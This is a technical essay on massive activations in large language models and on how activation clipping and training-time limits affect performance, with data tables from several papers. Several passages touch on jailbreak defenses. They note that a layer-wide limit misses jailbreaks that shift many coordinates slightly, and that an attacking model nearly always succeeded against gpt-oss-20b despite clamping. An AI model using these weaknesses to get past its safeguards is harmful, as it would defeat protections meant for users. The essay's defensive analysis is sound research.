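*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines a massive activation as a residual-stream value whose magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median. In Llama-2-7B, a text of about ten tokens produces about 40,000 residual-stream values after each layer. Their median magnitude is 0.2 and only 1% exceed 1.1, but the four largest are 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477. In Llama-2-70B, some values exceed 15,000.

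Massive activations occur in fixed places. In Llama-2-7B they are always in coordinates 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first period or line break. They appear suddenly after layer 2 and last until layer 30 of 32. In Llama-2-13B they occur only at the first token, while in Mixtral they also occur at words such as "and" and "of".

The largest activations hardly change in size from one text to another. Across 100 texts, the largest value in Llama-2-7B averaged 2,557, with a standard deviation of 141, or about 6% of the average. A typical value averaged 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.3, which is larger than the average.

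The model uses these values to give attention heads somewhere to put attention they don't need. A head's attention weights must add up to 1 across the tokens it can see, even when none of them is relevant. Kaul, Ma and colleagues point out in *From Attention to Activation* (2024) that only the first token is visible to every later token, so heads put their unneeded attention there.

Massive activations give the token that carries them nearly the same vector in every text. Before attention, the model divides each vector by its root mean square. If a vector has 4,096 coordinates, two of them 2,557 and −1,507 and the rest around 0.2, the divisor is about 46. The two large values become 55 and −32, and the others shrink to about 0.004, which removes almost all information about the original word. Heads that attend to this token therefore add nearly the same vector each time, like a bias.

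### What happens when someone removes them

Sun and colleagues changed the massive activations once, in the layer where they first appear, and let the rest of the computation run normally. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, and average accuracy on five sets of reasoning questions.

| Massive activations | Llama-2-7B, perplexity | Llama-2-7B, accuracy | Llama-2-13B, perplexity | Llama-2-13B, accuracy |
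|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | Infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to their average | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Zeroing at most four numbers left the models with no measurable ability on these questions, where random guessing would score about 40%. Zeroing the same number of median-sized values had no effect. The models also worked normally when each massive activation was fixed at its average, so its exact value in a given text carries almost no information.

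Other models react very differently. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on a wider range of models in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*. The table shows perplexity on WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles.

| Model | Unchanged | Set to zero | Set to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 4.99 | 26,200,000 | 4.99 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 |
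| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 101.73 | 8.05 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Phi-4-14B | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |

GPT-2, OPT-6.7B and Phi-2 barely changed either. Owen and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which models would collapse, so an engineer has to test each model separately. Even within the Gemma 2 family, zeroing multiplied one model's perplexity by more than 12 but raised the other's by 11%.

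The effect on the model also depends on where the activations are changed. An MLP layer in a Llama or Qwen model computes two vectors, multiplies them coordinate by coordinate, and maps the product back to the residual stream with a final matrix. Raman, Sharma and Zhang (2025), in *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models*, traced the massive activations to spikes in that product. Zeroing the spikes before the final matrix raised Qwen2.5-7B's perplexity from 6.52 to 6.64, while zeroing the massive activations after it raised perplexity to 71,836.

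The last matrix spreads each spike over all coordinates, which may explain the difference. Zeroing only the largest of the resulting values leaves the others unchanged, a combination that later layers never received in training. But Raman and colleagues also report that removing the spikes eliminates the massive activations in later layers. If the model depends on those activations, losing them should have done more damage, so the theory that they act as indispensable biases is probably incomplete.

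### Which limits leave the model intact

Clipping at the recorded maximum preserves massive activations. If the recorded maximum is 2,850 and a new text produces an activation of 2,900, clipping lowers it by about 2%. That should be harmless, since fixing the value at its average was harmless too. Replacing the 2,900 with zero could make Llama-2 produce nonsense.

A percentile limit shared by a whole layer is just as risky. In the ten-token example from Llama-2-7B, the 99th percentile is about 1.1, so clipping would reduce the activation of 2,622 to 1.1, which is almost the same as zeroing it. Raising the percentile hardly helps with long texts. A text of 4,096 tokens produces 16.8 million values per layer, of which at most four are massive in this model. About 17 values lie above even the 99.9999th percentile, so a limit set there would still clip all four.

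Setting a separate percentile limit for each coordinate doesn't solve the problem. Coordinate 1415 is massive at only one or two tokens, so its 99.9th percentile over 4,096 tokens is an ordinary value. The engineer has to clip such coordinates at their maximum or exempt them from clipping.

Activation Boundary Defense pulls coordinates toward an average in layer 12 of Llama-2-7B, which has the massive activations. The defended model still wrote recognizable refusals, so the defense probably leaves either the first token or the coordinates with massive activations unchanged. This is worth checking before reimplementing the defense, because applying the formula to every coordinate of every token could break the model.

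Profiling can also miss massive activations. Owen and colleagues found them in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B only when the input began with the start-of-text token. If an engineer leaves out this token during profiling, the recorded maximum will be far too low, and clipping will remove the massive activations when the model runs with the token. Zeroing the massive activations in Gemma-7B raised perplexity above 10²⁴.

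### When one large value loosens the limit for a whole layer

Keeping massive activations intact makes a layer-wide limit much weaker. Suppose a layer outputs 4,096 values, typically about 0.2. On ordinary text, one massive activation reaches 200, a thousand times the median, and the others never exceed 10. The limit is then 200 for all 4,096 values.

Now suppose a fault at a later token, which has no massive activation, turns a 0.2 into 150. The value is 15 times the ordinary maximum, but clipping leaves it alone. When the next layer normalizes the vector, the divisor is

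√((4,095 × 0.2² + 150²) / 4,096) ≈ 2.35

instead of 0.2, so every undamaged coordinate shrinks to about a twelfth of its proper size. With a separate limit of 10 for the damaged coordinate, the divisor would be 0.25, and the others would keep about four-fifths of their size.

Setting a separate limit for each coordinate therefore protects all coordinates except the few that hold massive activations. Those few have a loose limit at every token, although massive activations occur at only one or two. A special limit for the first token would solve this in Llama-2-13B, but Owen and colleagues found massive activations at ordinary words such as "polished" and "cold" in some other models.

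If a jailbreak shifted many coordinates slightly, they would stay far below a limit of 200. A layer-wide limit set at the maximum therefore does little harm to such a model's performance, partly because it almost never changes an activation.

### Limits that are present during training

A model can adapt to limits if they are in place while it learns. The clearest comparison comes from Ge, Yang and Nie (2026), in *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?*. SwiGLU is the usual way to compute the product inside an MLP layer:

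output = g × σ(g) × u, where σ(g) = 1/(1 + e^(−g))

Here g is the gate and u is the linear part. The output has no upper bound. Ge and colleagues trained some small models with SwiGLU and others with a bounded gate that rises to a peak and then falls back to zero. Compared with SwiGLU, the bounded gate gave a 0.11% lower loss in models with 9 million parameters and a 0.12% higher loss in models with 30 million.

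They also capped the gates of SwiGLU models that had already been trained. In the 30-million-parameter models, this raised the loss by 0.122, or 13% higher perplexity. That increase is about 28 times the difference in loss between the two designs when each model trained with its own gate from the start. The ratio is only a rough guide because the cap and the bounded gate have different shapes. Capping a trained model also raised the loss about four times as much at 30 million parameters as at 9 million, but two sizes this small are little evidence about commercial models.

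*InfiX-V1* (2026) describes a training run in which the model adapted to a clip added partway through, after the loss had begun to spike. The loss rose briefly because the weights had not learned to work with the limit. With further training, it dropped rapidly and eventually fell below that of a run without the clip.

Developers of large models use such limits because the product in SwiGLU can grow very fast. If g is large and both g and u double, the output roughly quadruples. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) limits u to between −10 and 10 and caps the gate at 10, so the product can't exceed 100. Its developers trained both versions of the model with these limits throughout and report that clamping removed outliers without reducing performance. A footnote in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) also mentions clamping in SwiGLU.

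StepFun's *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on a model with 196 billion parameters, describes the problem in more detail. The model's MLP layers contain many alternative sub-networks, called experts, and the model picks a few for each token. In the last layers, the outputs of one or two experts grew enormously while the others stayed normal. Rescaling the weights only delayed the growth, but clipping the activations inside the experts stopped it. The training loss looked the same with and without clipping, which suggests that clipping did little harm. But the loss had also looked normal while the outputs were growing, so it isn't a sensitive test.

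Google's Gemma 2, which *DeepSeek-V4* cites as a precedent, uses a smooth limit on logits:

capped score = c × tanh(score / c)

With c = 30, a score of 10 becomes 9.6 and a score of 60 becomes 28.9. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B* (2026) tests a modification called Softmax-Cap on a 1.2-billion-parameter model. The model's score rose by 0.002, which is within the noise.

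Some designs replace normalization with a tanh function. Owen and colleagues used one such method, Dynamic Tanh, to train a Llama-style model with a billion parameters. The largest activation fell from 1,416 to 47, and average accuracy fell from 50.3% to 49.9%. Adding a technique that rescales the weights during training brought accuracy back to 50.3%. But accuracy was 52.5% with rescaling alone, so the tanh function may still have lowered accuracy by about two points.

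Training can also remove the need for massive activations. Kaul and colleagues added 1 to the denominator of the softmax in attention, which lets a head give little weight to every token, and changed the optimizer, the procedure that updates the weights. The first token's share of attention fell from 65% to 3.3% and the outliers disappeared, with no loss of performance. OpenAI's gpt-oss models have a similar learned term in the denominator. An engineer could set much tighter layer-wide limits on a model without massive activations.

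Some of these changes don't carry over to other designs. Sun and colleagues eliminated massive activations in GPT-2 by giving each attention head an explicit bias to use instead. When Owen and colleagues tried this in their Llama-style model, the largest activation was 1,512, slightly higher than before.

Developers built these limits to keep training stable, which does not necessarily make a model secure. The model learns to do all its computation within the limits, including the computation that produces harmful answers. The gpt-oss-20b model has clamping built in, yet an attacking model trained against it nearly always succeeded.

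### Abilities that benchmarks may miss

Scores on short multiple-choice tests can change little while a model loses the ability to use long texts. In *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, Su, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied models that use ordinary attention in some layers and, in the rest, a version that takes less compute and has a fixed-size memory. Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3 share this design. In six small models, the researchers zeroed the four largest coordinates of the first token before each ordinary attention layer. Average accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 70.1% to 66.8%. On the hardest retrieval task, which requires finding a long identifier in a 4,096-token text, accuracy fell from 36.9% to 4.3%.

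Limits present during training may do similar harm. Su and colleagues trained two 393-million-parameter models on the same data in the same order. One used SwiGLU, and the other used smooth limits modeled on those of Kimi K3, with c = 4 for the gate and c = 25 for the linear part.

| Test | SwiGLU | With smooth limits |
|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 65.13% | 64.85% |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 38.62% | 38.61% |
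| Perplexity on WikiText | 16.71 | 16.95 |
| Retrieval, easiest task | 87.80% | 69.60% |
| Retrieval, middle task | 98.20% | 95.20% |
| Retrieval, hardest task | 40.40% | 17.40% |

The limits do almost no harm in the first three rows. The lower rows show a drop in retrieval scores, but they come from one training run per design, and these scores vary a great deal between runs. In another experiment in the paper, a model with 1.3 billion parameters scored 2.6% on the hardest task, while a smaller one with the same layout scored 25.8%. The drop is a good reason to test long contexts, but it is a poor estimate of how much the limits hurt performance.

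If clipping makes a model worse in one language, its average score across languages may barely change. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b on the same exam questions in 14 languages. At the highest reasoning setting, the model averaged 81.3%, scoring 85.9% in Spanish and 62.4% in Yoruba. If clipping lowered the Yoruba score by 14 points and changed nothing else, the average would fall by one point.

Rare topics are easy to miss in both profiling and testing. If one prompt in 100,000 concerns a particular medieval dialect, a profiling set of 10,000 random prompts has a 90% chance of containing none. The clipping limits then don't reflect that dialect, and a benchmark of 1,000 questions will almost certainly not include it either.

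Clipping's effect on creative writing is hard to measure because there is no correct answer to score. Clipping could make characters sound alike or steer every story toward the same ending while each text remained fluent. To detect this, readers need to compare several samples per prompt from the clipped and unclipped models, without knowing which model each sample came from.

### How to measure the loss

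A useful test compares the same model with and without clipping, one domain at a time:

1. Collect new prompts for each domain, none of them from the profiling data. Include several languages, long documents of different lengths, rare subjects, code and fiction.
2. Run each prompt with clipping on, and log every clip with its layer, coordinate, token position and size.
3. Report the share of prompts with at least one clip in each domain. Check massive activations separately, since one clip there can matter more than thousands elsewhere.
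4. Rerun the prompts without clipping, using the same random seed, and compare the two answers to each prompt.
5. Report the loss in the worst domain next to the average, with a margin of error for each.
6. For fiction and emotional conversations, ask readers to choose between the two versions without knowing which is which.

When limits are set at the recorded maximum, only prompts for which the log shows a clip need a second run. If no clip occurs during a prompt or its answer, clipping cannot have changed the result. With one limit per layer and 10,000 profiling inputs, the earlier formula predicts clips in about 320 of 100,000 similar prompts. A percentile limit acts on nearly every prompt, so nearly all of them need a second run. Parallel computation can also change an answer slightly from run to run, so a small sample should go through the unclipped model twice to measure how much answers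 vary without clipping.

Comparing answers in pairs makes small losses visible. Suppose the model gets about 80% of 2,000 questions right. Clipping turns 30 right answers wrong and 10 wrong answers right, a net loss of 1 percentage point. With b answers lost, c gained and n questions, the standard error of the loss is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(40 − 0.2) / 2,000 ≈ 0.32 points

The 95% confidence interval is then about 0.4 to 1.6 points, so the loss is probably real. If the tester instead treated the two overall scores as if they came from different sets of questions, the standard error would be about 1.3 points, and a 1-point loss would look like noise.

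The worst domain needs a second test on fresh questions to give a fair estimate of its loss, because the lowest of many results is partly bad luck. With 20 domains and a standard error of 0.32 points in each, the worst domain would show a loss of about 0.6 points on average even if clipping did no harm.
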